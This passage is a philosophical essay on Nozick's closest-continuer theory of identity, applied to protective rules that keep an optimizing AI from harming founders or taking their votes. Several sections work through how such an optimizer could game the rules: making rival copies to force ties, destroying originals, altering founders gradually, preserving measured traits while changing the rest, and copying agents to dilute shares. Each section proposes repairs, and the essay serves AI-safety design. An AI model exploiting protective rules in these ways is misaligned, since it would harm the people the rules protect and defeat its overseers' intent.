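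Under the global version, nobody can tell during the overlap which agent will turn out to be the founder. Nozick saw that this complicates punishment, since the person in the new body might commit a crime during the overlap, reasoning that the person the police later arrest did not yet exist. A protective rule has a similar problem, because the optimizer needs to know when it acts whom it must leave alone.

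### How people weigh the dimensions

If closeness depends partly on people's own views of themselves, evidence about those views is useful. Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 American residents or citizens, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, to imagine an accident during space travel. The traveller enters hyperspace as one person and leaves as two, A and B. The traveller's body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions each go to either A or B, and the other gets the equivalent from a random person of the same age and gender. There are 32 ways to distribute these five things, and each participant saw one.

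The 704 participants in the first experiment divided $100,000 of compensation between the two continuers before the split. Equal division was the most common choice, but on average participants gave more to the continuer who kept their memory and to the one who kept their personality. Body, friends and possessions had no significant effect.

Some participants may have divided the money equally just to be fair, so the second experiment made the estate indivisible. Its 821 participants had to name one continuer as the sole heir.

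| What a continuer kept | Significant effect on the division of money | Multiplied the odds of inheriting by |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | Yes | 9.52 |
| Personality and psychology | Yes | 3.73 |
| Body and appearance | No | 1.58 |
| Friends | No | 1.45 |
| Possessions | No | 1.18 (not significant) |

The coefficients that Woike and colleagues report imply that participants would choose a continuer with only the original's memory about half the time, even against a rival with the original's personality, body, friends and possessions.

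When asked separately what matters for identity, participants in the second experiment put memories and personality at the top and possessions at the bottom. They put moral values below both memories and personality, which conflicts with earlier work by Strohminger and Nichols, in which losing moral traits seemed to change a person most. This conflict leaves it unclear whether a founder whose values change is still the same founder, which the designer of a protective rule will want to know.

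Many participants also rejected the tie verdict. Some agreed they would be both people after the accident, although this breaks the transitivity of identity. They were more inclined to say so when memory went to one continuer and personality to the other. Some still gave this answer in the second experiment, which offered an all-or-nothing choice. Other participants said they would no longer exist. Woike and colleagues found groups of answers that fitted the different outcomes of Nozick's procedure, and others that fitted none of them.

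These experiments give a designer a reasonable default for humans, with most of the weight on memory and personality and none on possessions. Woike and colleagues recognise that the experiments don't establish that this weighting is correct. The participants were mostly young Americans imagining an accident with no real money at stake, and they disagreed about the importance of bodies and friends in ways the averages don't show. The results may also not carry over well to artificial agents. Memory may be a good sign of identity in humans partly because nobody can copy it, but a program's memory is easy to copy.

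### The "only x and y" objection

The main philosophical objection to Nozick's criterion is that it makes a person's identity depend on other individuals. According to the "only x and y" principle, whether a later individual y is the same as an earlier individual x can depend only on x, y and the relations between them, not on whether a third individual exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* attributes this view to Noonan and David Wiggins, but suggests there may be good reasons to reject it for persons.

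The argument began in 1956, when Bernard Williams imagined a man, Charles, who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the man who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Williams argued that these apparent memories don't make Charles Fawkes, because another man, Robert, could have the same ones at the same time. Charles and Robert can't both be Fawkes, and neither has the better claim. If Charles is not Fawkes when Robert exists, Williams argued, then he is not Fawkes when Robert doesn't exist either, because Charles's relation to Fawkes is the same in both cases.

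Williams aimed this only at theories that base identity on psychology. He accepted that a body might split like an amoeba, but thought that coming from a split was a real difference in a body's history. Noonan replies with the half-brain cases. If surgeons destroy one half of a man's brain and transplant the other, anyone who accepts brain transplants as survival should say that he survives. If they transplant both halves into different bodies, each half may have exactly the same history as the transplanted half in the first case. The only difference is that the other half has also survived. So the problem affects physical theories too, and Nozick's willingness to let a rival's existence affect whether someone survives seems less eccentric.

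Wiggins's 1980 version uses the ship of Theseus. He argued that, on Nozick's theory, one could point to the ship made of old planks and say that it would have been Theseus's ship if the repaired one had not existed. Wiggins objected that a thing cannot have been a different thing from the one it is. Noonan, who also rejects Nozick's theory, thinks this objection fails. Nozick treated objects as extended in time and made up of successive stages, and on his view the rivals are ship-stages competing to belong to the original ship. The ship made from the old planks when there is a rival need not be the same ship as the one they would have formed without it. Baber agrees that the theory doesn't make identity contingent in the way Wiggins feared.

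Noonan argues that this escape has an equally strange consequence. If those are two different ships, then the ship of old planks would never have existed without its rival. Similarly, one could tell either survivor of a double half-brain transplant that they were lucky the other operation succeeded, because otherwise they would never have existed, even though the other operation had no effect on them.

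He then restates the principle in terms of events, so that Nozick cannot avoid it by redescribing the objects. Suppose two events belong to the history of one ship. If every event in that history also occurs in another possible situation, differing at most in its relations to things elsewhere, then the two events must belong to the history of one ship there too. Nozick has to deny this, because on his theory the same crew reassembling the same planks in the same way might begin a new ship or continue an old one, depending on what other ships are nearby.

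### Replies to the objection

Nozick thought the Vienna Circle refuted the principle, since the status of the Istanbul group depends on what happened in America. Noonan answers that the Istanbul members claimed a title in 1943 and found in 1945 that they were not entitled to it. He accepts that rivals can affect who has the best claim to a name, but denies that they can affect which things exist. On his account, if two later ships each continue the original closely enough, there were two ships all along, which shared their early history. I think Noonan has the stronger argument where the theories disagree about existence. Still, two ships in one place is also a strange result, and it resembles David Lewis's treatment of dividing persons.

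Nozick also claimed that his theory could explain conflicting intuitions that Williams had described. In one case, A and B enter a machine, and the person who comes out in A's body has B's memories and character, while the person in B's body has A's. Most of us would say that they have swapped bodies. In the other case, you learn that somebody will torture you, but will first replace your psychology with someone else's. Most of us would still fear the torture, as if we would be there to feel it. Yet your body goes through the same changes in the second case as A's does in the first. Nozick argued that our intuitions differ because A has a closer continuer in B's body after the swap, while in the torture case nobody continues you more closely than the person in your own body.

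Noonan points out that the closest-predecessor condition undermines this explanation. If the new psychology came from B, the person who is tortured has B, not A, as closest predecessor. A therefore ceases to exist, contrary to the intuition Nozick wanted to save. If the same psychology had arisen from some other cause, B would not be a predecessor, and A might survive. Noonan finds it absurd that A's survival could depend on where the psychology came from. Nozick can't easily drop the condition, because without it two agents that merge could both be the same agent as the result.

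Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick's theory on more general grounds. Slors argues that the theory is genuinely metaphysical, although its claim that human beings can divide but persons cannot may suggest that "person" is only a practical category. On Slors's account, the theory is externalist, meaning that facts outside a person help determine that person's identity, and it addresses a problem that no internalist theory can solve.

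Baber accepts that there is no logical fault in letting outside facts determine identity, and finds the idea plausible for artefacts. An insurer may have to decide whether a rebuilt ship is the one it insured, and a tax assessor whether a remodelled house is still the historic one. But people feel strongly that their own survival can't depend on something that has no effect on them. Baber prefers the stage theory, on which a person is strictly a momentary stage and persists by standing in the right causal relation to later stages. A person can stand in that relation to two later people at once.

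### What a designer can use

A designer can stipulate that A's place on a protected list goes to A's closest continuer without settling this dispute or asserting that the continuer is A. A place on the list is more like the title "the Vienna Circle" than like a person's existence, and even Noonan allows that the best claimant to a title may depend on who else claims it.

That suits shares, because there is a fixed amount and somebody has to receive it. It is a poor fit for non-interference rights, because an agent that has every quality the rule requires should not lose its protection when another agent has slightly more of them. For these rights, the designer can keep the causal test and the minimum score but drop the comparison with rivals, so that every continuer close enough to A has a full right. In the example above, P and Q would both have a full right under the first two weightings,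 including the one that produced a tie. Whether the optimizer may harm Q would then depend only on Q's relation to A, as the "only x and y" principle requires. Protecting both also removes the need to wait to see which of two overlapping agents lasts longer.

Before the system starts, the designer still has to specify the dimensions, their weights, the minimum closeness, the required lead over rivals and the earlier stage with which candidates are compared. Each founder could register its own weights then, which respects Nozick's view that they are partly the founder's to choose. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent the problem in Barrette's example, where a later change of mind alters the test. For rights, I would compare each stage with the one before it, because comparing with the original would eventually remove protection from founders merely for having lived a long time.

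A tie would still leave A's share without a single owner, so the rule would need a separate clause for dividing it. A clear winner keeps its place only until a closer continuer appears, and an optimizer may be able to build one.

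## How an optimizer can manipulate the closest-continuer test

Nozick's examples are mostly accidents, illnesses and imaginary machines, and rarely involve anyone arranging the candidates to get a particular answer. An optimizer that gains when a founder loses protection can manipulate the test by building a new candidate, destroying an existing one, changing a founder slowly, or changing only the traits that the test doesn't measure. Philosophers have described most of these cases, though not as attacks on a protective rule.

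The numbers below are invented. Most of the cases use one of the weightings from the earlier example, with memory at 0.5, values at 0.4 and hardware at 0.1. To qualify as the continuer, a candidate must score at least 0.6 and lead its rivals by at least 0.05.

### Creating a rival

Suppose B has lived undisturbed for several decades. Compared with the record of B from the list's date, B scores 0.9 on memory, 0.8 on values and 1 on hardware, for a total of 0.87. The optimizer builds a second agent from that record and runs it on a new machine. The copy scores 1 on memory, 1 on values and 0 on hardware, for a total of 0.90. Neither leads by 0.05, so they tie and B's place on the list is empty. The optimizer has not touched B, who may not know that the copy exists. It could empty a list of five founders by making one such copy of each.

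Comparing B with its own previous stage makes the attack harder. An unchanged B then scores 1 and a perfect copy scores 0.9, so B keeps its place. But this works only because hardware counts for more than the required lead. If w is the weight on hardware and m is the required lead, a perfect copy scores 1 − w, and it ties with an unchanged founder whenever:

w < m

A designer might well set w very low, since the people Woike and colleagues surveyed gave the body no significant weight when they divided money between two continuers. At w = 0.04, any perfect copy produces a tie. A larger required lead also helps the attacker. Nozick suggested that a continuer might have to beat its competitors decisively. If the required lead is 0.2, a copy that scores only 0.81 disqualifies a founder who scores 1.

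The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result for theories on which a person survives only if nobody else continues them too. In its example, someone knocks you unconscious, transplants one of your brain hemispheres into another body and takes you home before you wake. If the transplant succeeds, such a theory implies that you are dead, although you notice nothing. Nozick's theory improves on this by counting the closer candidate as you, but it still implies that you are dead if neither candidate is clearly closer. Baber quotes the philosopher Dean Zimmerman's advice to some Christian materialists to "learn to live with the closest continuer theory". A metaphysician may be able to do that because ties between persons are still imaginary, but it is much harder for a designer whose optimizer can produce ties on demand.

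The tie verdict also creates bad incentives for founders. Noonan reports that Nozick thought it unreasonable for someone about to divide to pay a lot of money to have all but one of the continuers eliminated, even though on his theory this would ensure the person's survival. Under a protective rule, paying could be quite reasonable, because B is safe from the optimizer only once the copy is gone. An optimizer instructed to keep every founder in existence would have the same reason to destroy copies.

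Dropping the comparison between candidates protects non-interference rights from this attack, but shares still need an owner. One way to protect shares is to let an undisturbed original keep its status whatever else exists. B then keeps its share even if a copy scores higher.

The optimizer could exploit the word "undisturbed" by disturbing B slightly and then arguing that the guarantee had lapsed. It would be better to guarantee that nothing the optimizer does can end the original's status. This version is less accurate, since a founder who has changed beyond recognition would still vote as the founder. It is also unclear which agent is the original when a program moves between machines, because a move usually means copying the program and deleting the source. The designer would have to specify which moves count as ordinary operation, and log those moves.

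Another repair is to rule that candidates made by the optimizer don't count as rivals. The optimizer could get around this by having someone else make them, for example by selling cheap copying equipment to B's admirers. The rule therefore has to cover any candidate whose creation the optimizer caused or encouraged, and somebody has to trace the causes. Parfit distinguished three views of how one stage of a person must bring about the next: by the normal cause, by any reliable cause, or by any cause at all. Requiring the normal cause would exclude every scanned copy without anyone having to investigate who ordered it. But it would also prevent a dying human from continuing as an upload, and it might not exclude copies of an artificial founder, for whom copying may be the normal cause.

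A copy that the test disregards as a rival should still be protected. Otherwise, the optimizer could make minds much like B and treat them however it liked.

### Replacing the original

Suppose an original scores 1 and its copy scores 0.9. While both exist, the original holds the founder's place. If the optimizer destroys the original, the copy becomes the founder, because it is the only candidate left and its score is above the 0.6 threshold. There are still five founders, and the optimizer has not broken a rule that only forbids it from ending a founder's existence.

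The replacement need not be a good copy either. An agent with all of the founder's memories, a quarter of its values and new hardware scores:

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6

The optimizer could replace a founder who opposes it with an agent who remembers the same life and is much easier to deal with, but who still just meets the test's minimum for a continuer.

Williams raised the philosophical version of this problem when he reviewed Nozick's book. He asked how my reasons to fear for some future person could depend on whether somebody with a better claim to be me "had been killed off". In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, David Gordon complained that Nozick had a section on this question. Williams replied that Nozick had mostly explained why we should care about our closest continuers, given that they are the best we can get, but had not explained our conviction that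 a closest continuer may not be enough. Williams thought this conviction was part of the everyday outlook, though he allowed that Nozick's theory could still be correct.

Nozick had noticed this difficulty in "beaming", the science-fiction method of travel in which one machine sends a description of a person's body and another rebuilds it elsewhere. Readers of such stories accept that the traveller survives. But suppose the senders intend only to make a duplicate, and somebody happens to shoot the original during transmission. Nozick thought this accidental death might not be enough to make the duplicate the same person. He then imagined that dematerialising the original cost far more than leaving it in place, so travellers might choose the cheaper process and have the body left behind destroyed in some other way. He left these questions unresolved.

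His treatment of overlaps makes matters worse for a designer, because a rule based on it would reward an optimizer for killing quickly. If survival in a new body depends on how briefly the old one lingers, an optimizer that kills the original within a minute of making the copy has moved the founder, while one that waits three years has killed the founder.

Dropping the comparison between candidates does not fully solve the problem. If the rule checks only whether some agent above the minimum exists after each act, the optimizer can still destroy an original as long as a copy starts up. The rule has to protect each running agent, so that ending one without its consent is a violation whatever exists afterwards.

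A founder's status can then pass to a successor only if the founder consented beforehand. A founder who wants to travel by scanner, or to leave a failing body, can name the successor and the circumstances in advance.

This is probably the most useful repair, but some founders will die without having given instructions. Suppose C dies in an accident and a recent backup exists. Once running, the backup can have its own full right to non-interference because it is close enough to C, but it can't take C's share, even if C would obviously have wanted it to. The designer can make such cases rarer by asking every founder for instructions at the start. Those instructions may be a poor guide several centuries later, so founders also need to be able to revise them. The optimizer may then try to engineer the revisions, as it may with any consent.

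### Changing a founder gradually

Suppose the designer raises the minimum closeness to 0.7. The optimizer alters C in steps, each with a closeness of 0.95 to the one before, and the losses compound.

| Step | Closeness to the previous stage | Closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.735 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.698 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.358 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.077 |

Every version passes when compared with the one before it, but the version at step seven fails when compared with the original. Requiring greater closeness at each step hardly helps, because the optimizer can take smaller steps more often. If each step preserves 99% of C, C still falls below 0.7 at step 36.

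Allowing chains of small changes avoids a contradiction. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul breaks a neighbour's window as a boy and still remembers it as a young teacher. In old age he remembers his early teaching but has forgotten the window. If identity required direct memory, the boy would be the teacher and the teacher would be the old man, but the old man would not be the boy. Many psychological theories therefore rely on continuity, meaning overlapping chains of connections. Under continuity, the old man is correctly identified with the boy, but C is also identified with the agent at the start of its chain, since every link in that chain is as strong as the links in Paul's.

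The optimizer gains whether the designer compares C with the original or step by step, because both tests determine C's status and neither penalises the optimizer for what it did to C. If the designer compares C with the original, C fails the test at step seven and loses protection, which is what the optimizer wanted. If the designer compares step by step, C stays on the list as an altered founder who may vote as the optimizer wishes.

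The repair is to judge changes that the optimizer caused separately from the founder's own growth. Let g be the fraction of closeness that C keeps in a decade after its own growth, and o the fraction it keeps after the optimizer's influence. C's closeness to the stage a decade earlier is then:

g × o

C keeps its place whatever happens to g. The rule multiplies the values of o over time, and the optimizer violates it if the product falls below a limit, say 0.9. If g is 0.98 and o is 0.97, C is about 95% close to its previous stage each decade, roughly as before. The product of the o values is 0.913 after three decades and 0.885 after four, so the optimizer breaks the rule in the fourth decade. At the end of that decade, C is still about 82% close to the original.

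Assessing the optimizer's influence separately also avoids Noonan's objection to letting the source of a change decide whether a person survives it. The source affects whether the optimizer has broken the rule, but not C's status.

The weak point is measuring o, which in principle depends on what C would have been like without the optimizer. Nobody can know that if the optimizer has spent a century running schools, hospitals and news services. The formula also assumes that the two influences can be separated, which is doubtful if the optimizer introduces C to a friend who then changes C's mind. A designer could count only influences that are easier to record, such as direct edits to a program, drugs and private messages, but a patient optimizer could then work through C's surroundings.

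### Preserving the score and changing everything else

A weighted sum lets a high score on one trait make up for a low score on another. Suppose the optimizer leaves D's memory and hardware exactly as they were and replaces every one of D's values. D's score is then:

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6

D passes after a single operation, even though its values are entirely different. Setting a separate minimum for each dimension prevents this manipulation. But a founder with severe amnesia would then fail the memory minimum, so the designer also needs the guarantee that an original keeps its status.

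Separate minimums don't help with traits that the test leaves out. Suppose the score for values comes from 200 questions. The optimizer trains D to give the same answers as before, while changing D's sense of humour, attachments and willingness to refuse requests. D scores a perfect 1. If the measured traits make up only half of what matters and the other traits match by just 0.1, a complete test would give:

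0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

D would fail that test. The designer can make the attack harder by adding questions or keeping some of them secret. But nobody has a complete list of what makes someone the person they are, and a capable optimizer may guess the secret questions.

Cooper gives a reason to think no such list would be enough. On Cooper's reading of Nozick, a weighted list of someone's traits leaves out that the person chose the traits and set the weights. Cooper illustrates the loss of this self-definition with Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user whatever experiences they would like. As Cooper describes it, the programmer determines the user's inner life as well as what the user sees and hears. Someone who plugs in to live as a politician makes only the choices the programmer designed. An optimizer could similarly keep D's memories and stated values intact while scripting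 D's decisions.

Cooper prefers the physicist David Deutsch's idea of a virtual-reality generator, which changes only sensory input and leaves belief, desire and choice to the user. A designer could similarly forbid the optimizer to alter D's mind except through D's ordinary perception. This rule is close to Critch's requirement that outside influences reach an agent's interior only through its passive boundary. The rule would prevent scripted decisions, but the optimizer could still deceive D by controlling everything D sees.

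The designer should therefore never accept an alteration on the basis of a high score. They can use the score to identify a successor when the original is gone, and judge what the optimizer does to a living founder by whether the founder agreed to it.

### The risk of freezing people as they were

Most of these repairs discourage change, and a careless version could stop people from growing. Suppose the designer tells the optimizer to keep every founder at least 0.7 close to the original. E changes by only 2% a decade, entirely through its own choices. E's closeness falls to 0.709 after seventeen decades and 0.695 after eighteen. To obey the instruction, the optimizer must stop E from learning, or undo some of what E has learned, before the eighteenth decade ends.

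The separate account avoids this by limiting only what the optimizer itself does. Even so, the optimizer's safest course would be to avoid E entirely. It could refuse to teach E physics or to warn E about a bad investment, since either might change E's outlook. In the surgeon example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a protector makes the same mistake on a smaller scale by stopping an operation its patient has agreed to. The limit therefore has to exempt changes that a founder asks for, but the optimizer can exploit that exemption by influencing what founders ask for.

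This conflict remains wherever the limit is set. A designer could reasonably set a strict limit on direct edits to a mind, which are easy to identify and rarely needed without consent, and a fairly loose one on conversation and teaching. This would allow some slow manipulation so that founders can live ordinary lives.

### Russia, Yugoslavia and the agreement of other claimants

These repairs all concern the candidates, the founder and the optimizer. Another possible check is whether others with a stake in the founder's place accept a candidate's claim to it. In the early 1990s, two states claimed the United Nations seats of larger states that had broken up, and the UN accepted only one of the claims.

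The texts are in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994). On 8 December 1991, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed "as a subject of international law and a geopolitical reality". On 21 December, eleven former Soviet republics, including Russia, met at Alma-Ata and declared that the Soviet Union "ceases to exist". The Commonwealth's heads of state also decided to support Russia's permanent membership of the Security Council. Three days later Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, told the UN that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership with the Commonwealth's support.

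The United Nations' *Russian Federation* page still gives this as the basis of Russia's membership. It counts eleven supporting countries, but one of them was Russia itself. None of the other ten gave up a seat of its own. Belarus and Ukraine had been UN members since 1945, and the remaining eight applied as new members.

Yugoslavia's case went differently. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, claimed to continue the UN membership of the old six-republic federation. In *Resolution 777 (1992)*, the UN Security Council recalled its earlier finding that this claim "has not been generally accepted". It considered that the old state had ceased to exist and that the new one could not continue its membership automatically, and recommended that the new state apply for membership and stay out of the General Assembly's work in the meantime. The Council adopted the text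 by twelve votes to none, with China, India and Zimbabwe abstaining. The General Assembly followed the recommendation in its own resolution, *Recommendation of the Security Council of 19 September 1992* (1992).

In both cases, the old state had officially ceased to exist and a large remaining part claimed its seat. Closeness alone doesn't obviously explain the different results. Judging from the documents, the difference seems to have been that Russia could cite acceptance by others and the Federal Republic could not.

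Still, the Russian case is weaker evidence for the value of agreement than it first appears. European Pravda's *What Should Ukraine Do to Remove Russia from UN* (2022) argues that the Alma-Ata decision was legally void because the UN has no procedure for transferring membership. IPS News (2022) quotes an account in which most diplomats were away or celebrating a holiday when Russia's claim arrived, nobody objected immediately, and the Council's president treated silence as consent without calling a meeting. In the same account, Russia was much smaller than the Soviet Union and not clearly the same state, but the permanent members did not want to reopen the question of membership. The permanent members' interests may have mattered as much as the republics' support.

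If a founder has left no instructions, a protective rule could use agreement among agents to help decide who takes the founder's share. The agreement should be explicit, because if silence counted, an optimizer could choose a moment when nobody was likely to object. Only agents that the rule covered before the dispute should have a say. Otherwise, the optimizer could make ten copies of A and have them all endorse an eleventh.

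Other founders may also have a reason to reject a good claim. If A's fifth of the votes goes to B, C, D and E whenever nobody succeeds A, each of them rises from 20% to 25% by rejecting every candidate. The rule should hold A's share in reserve during the dispute, so that nobody gains by prolonging it. Non-interference rights should not depend on agreement, because the other founders could then vote to leave a candidate unprotected. Even for voting shares, the parties may never agree if two continuers have equally good claims and neither will give way. The rule must then divide A's share between them.

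## Dividing and combining claims when agents are copied or merged

Wei Dai's 2010 story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* takes place in 2045, when the villain, Dr. Evil, is about to lose the race to build the first machine intelligence. In a week his rivals will run CEV with equal weight for every human. Dr. Evil can already scan and run human minds, though too slowly to catch up, so he decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies compress to little more than the size of one. In case CEV treats identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. If 8 billion other people are alive, their combined weight is now:

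8 billion / (1 trillion + 8 billion) ≈ 0.8%

An early cutoff date would keep these copies off a starting list. But a hybrid rule also needs an update rule to cover copies that appear later, and the same trick can work there, depending on what the update rule gives each copy.

Under a protective rule, only the agents' shares depend on how many agents there are, so copying and merging don't seem to doom the rule. One commenter on the story was more pessimistic, concluding that any ethical theory that depends on counting people "appears doomed", because future minds will probably fork and merge as routinely as computer processes do.

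### What happens to a person who divides

Philosophers call this kind of division fission. *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks 1997) quotes Parfit's version, in which surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body. Parfit saw three possible outcomes: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two people, or he survives as both. He rejected all three. He would have survived if only one half had reached a new body, so it is odd to say that he dies because both did. Nothing favours one of the two people over the other, and a single person with two bodies and a divided mind would be very strange.

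Parfit's answer was to stop treating identity as what matters. As Savage (2018) restates the argument in *What Matters in Survival*, people want to survive so that their psychology continues. The patient's psychology can continue fully in each of two successors, although the patient can't be identical with both.

Lewis kept identity but changed how persons are counted. In 1976 he proposed that a person is a series of momentary stages, and that when A divides, there were two persons all along, who shared their early stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Taken literally, this could complicate a vote, because if A makes nine copies next year, ten persons are already present in A today and might all claim a share now. Lewis dealt with such cases by counting persons who share a present stage as one. A designer who follows him would give A one share until it is copied, but his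 theory doesn't specify what shares the ten should have afterwards.

Merricks argues that what would happen under each of two conditions alone doesn't settle what would happen under both. He imagines Murphy, a modest meteorologist who would sing if he were in the shower and would calmly read the forecast if he were on television. It doesn't follow that he would do both if somebody televised his shower. Parfit's question depends on the same faulty inference, that if each operation alone would preserve the patient, the two together would preserve the patient twice. Merricks uses this point to defend definite facts about identity, but it applies equally well to shares. Either of two copies of A would have had A's whole fifth if it existed alone. That is no reason for each to have a whole fifth when both exist, since the second fifth would have to come from B, C, D and E.

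Savage agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, but argues that at most one successor can preserve what does matter. The reasons Savage collects from other philosophers include that people can hardly imagine themselves living two futures at once, and that rational planning presupposes a single future self. These reasons concern what A should hope for before dividing. Savage also takes from Susan Wolf a practical reason that is more relevant to a designer, which is that it is hard to see how anyone could sensibly divide one person's property rights and obligations among several successors.

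### Four rules for shares

Suppose A makes nine copies of itself, so that ten instances of A exist alongside B, C, D and E. The designer could choose among four rules.

| Rule | Each instance of A | A's line in total | B, C, D and E each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full share for every copy | 7.1% | 71.4% | 7.1% |
| A share for the original only | 20% for the original, 0% for the copies | 20% | 20% |
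| A share for one named heir | 20% for the heir, 0% for the others | 20% | 20% |
| Division of the founder's share | 2% | 20% | 20% |

Under the first rule, A takes control of every majority vote by copying itself. The rule also endangers the others if the shares are resources. Suppose the common stock yields 100 units a year and a human founder needs 5 to live. Once A has sixteen copies, there are 21 recipients, and each gets about 4.8 units. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the same problem for a universal basic income. If digital minds that copy themselves rapidly have an equal claim to it, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs, towards what a digital mind needs.

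If only the original keeps the share, an agent gains nothing by copying itself. This rule works fairly well for humans. With software, the original may be hard to identify, and if an agent is copied nine times, the nine copies have no vote even though they have the same memories and concerns as the original.

The third rule lets A choose who will hold the share. A commenter on Dai's story, jimrandomh, recommended agreeing on detailed rules before making the first copy, while you don't know which copy you will be. A would then have a reason to choose an arrangement that all ten could accept. But if A names a single heir, the optimizer can gain the whole fifth by winning over that one agent, compared with only 2% per copy if A divides the share equally.

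Division has more support in the literature than the other rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop people from winning elections with "voting-clones", for instance by requiring people to share their voting power with their copies. They think a restriction that would be acceptable for humans who could duplicate themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds.

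RogerDearnaley, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes in *3. Uploading* that each original biological person have one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. Under this scheme, someone who uploads destructively passes these to the upload. If the upload then duplicates itself, or if the biological original is still alive, the instances must split the single allotment or assign it among themselves. Creating a new vote therefore requires creating a new biological person, which is slow and expensive.

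In *After Alignment*, a December 2023 dialogue with RogerDearnaley, Seth Herd objected to splitting a vote between copies. He argued that two uploads who have lived apart for a thousand years are clearly no longer the same person. RogerDearnaley replied that anyone who dislikes splitting a vote should not copy themselves, but he also called the rule a "bandaid" and welcomed better ideas.

Herd's point is fair. After long enough, two copies of A may differ as much as B and C do, yet each has half as much say. Giving copies full shares once they have diverged would fix this, but founders could exploit the rule by waiting. At the earlier example's drift of 5% per decade, two copies that change independently fall below a closeness of 0.6 to each other after five decades. If 0.6 is the threshold for counting as separate agents, A's ten instances then receive ten full shares and hold 71% of the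 vote. They could reach the threshold sooner by changing themselves on purpose, or appear to reach it by pretending to have changed. A safer rule would make diverged copies ask the other founders for additional shares, as an outsider would have to, but the unfairness would remain whenever the others refused.

### Making division work

A rule for dividing claims has to specify what happens when a copy makes further copies. Suppose A becomes two agents, A1 and A2, with 10% each, and A1 then makes eight copies of itself. If the rule divides the line's fifth equally among all ten agents, A1 and its copies together hold 18% and A2 holds 2%. This repeats Dr. Evil's attack inside a single line. If each agent can divide only what it already holds, A2 keeps its 10%, and A1 and its eight copies have about 1.1% each. Inheritance law has a similar method, called distribution per stirpes, in which a dead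 heir's children divide that heir's portion without reducing anyone else's.

The optimizer can also use division against a founder who never wanted copies. If it makes 99 copies of B, and the rule divides B's share equally among B and the copies, B's vote falls from 20% to 0.2%. The copies control the remaining 19.8%, and the optimizer may have altered them slightly so that they agree with it. A copy should therefore take part of a founder's share only if that founder agreed to both the copying and the division. An unauthorised copy has a full non-interference right but no vote. This is hard on the copy, which didn't choose how it came to exist, but any other arrangement would let the optimizer take votes by making copies.

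Dividing resources may also leave each copy with too little to live on. If A's line receives 20 units and divides them among ten instances that each need 5, each gets only 2. Shulman and Bostrom mention that in a world of very fast reproduction, prospective parents could be required to post a bond that would meet their offspring's needs. The same requirement for copying would put the cost on A, who decides how many copies to make.

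Obligations are the harder part of Wolf's question. If A can divide a debt to B among its copies, it could give all its resources to one copy and the whole debt to another. The designer can prevent this by making every instance of A that existed when the debt arose, and every later copy of those instances, liable for the full amount until somebody pays it. B can then collect from whichever instance has the money. A copy may have to pay for another's bad decisions, so this liability should probably not extend to debts that another instance takes on after the split.

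Voting thresholds can cause a smaller distortion. Suppose a decision needs votes worth at least four of the five founders' shares. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a voter's power is the probability that, when voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, that voter turns it from losing to winning. With five undivided founders, each scores 20%. If A splits into two halves that vote independently, the halves together score 26.7%, and B, C, D and E score 18.3% each. If the decision must be unanimous, the two halves together score 33.3%, because each has a veto however small its share. The designer can avoid this by having A's line vote internally and then cast its one-fifth share as a block, but six of A's ten instances could then control the votes of all ten.

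### Why rights should not be divided

RogerDearnaley's proposal has copies divide human rights along with votes. This would be a serious mistake for non-interference rights. Suppose the optimizer loses 100 points for killing the holder of a full right and would gain 60 points from killing A. The penalty deters it. If copies divide the right equally, the penalty for killing one of n instances is:

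100 / n

With two instances, killing one loses the optimizer 50 points and gains it 60, so it comes out ahead. The optimizer can also make the copy itself. If copying A uses 1 point, then copying A and killing the original loses 51 points and gains 60. With a hundred instances, each killing loses only 1 point, and killing all of them loses no more than killing A alone would have at the start.

Replacing the penalty with a flat prohibition doesn't help, because half a prohibition on killing either forbids the act or doesn't. If it does, the designer has not really divided the right, and if it doesn't, copying an agent removes its protection.

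Some philosophical views imply that duplicates matter less. A forum essay, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, describes the Ignore-Copies view, which holds that running an exact copy of a happy experience on a second computer adds no happiness to the world. The argument is that an experience has no well-defined number of physical copies, so the number can't matter. On this view, deleting one of two perfectly synchronised copies might destroy nothing of value.

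Even if that is correct, it makes a poor exception to a protective rule. Two copies stop being exact duplicates as soon as they receive different inputs, and the optimizer would have a strong incentive to claim that they were still identical. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A designer can leave this open too, because protecting both copies usually takes few resources.

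Dr. Evil's archive of a trillion copies shows how little it can take to give every copy a full right. Each copy has had a unique experience, so one could argue that each is an agent that has run and is now paused. A paused agent should keep its right, since otherwise the optimizer could pause anyone it wanted to delete. Giving every copy a full right only requires the optimizer to leave one archive alone, whereas giving every copy a full share would give them more than 99% of the vote.

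Full rights would be a greater burden on artificial founders that routinely use temporary copies in their work. If a copy is close enough to A to be a continuer, nobody may delete it after the job without its consent. A can pause and store such copies, or use helpers too unlike itself to count as continuers. Either would be inconvenient, but an exemption for temporary copies would let the optimizer create a copy of A for one task, call it temporary and delete it.

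### Voting rules that extra identities cannot exploit

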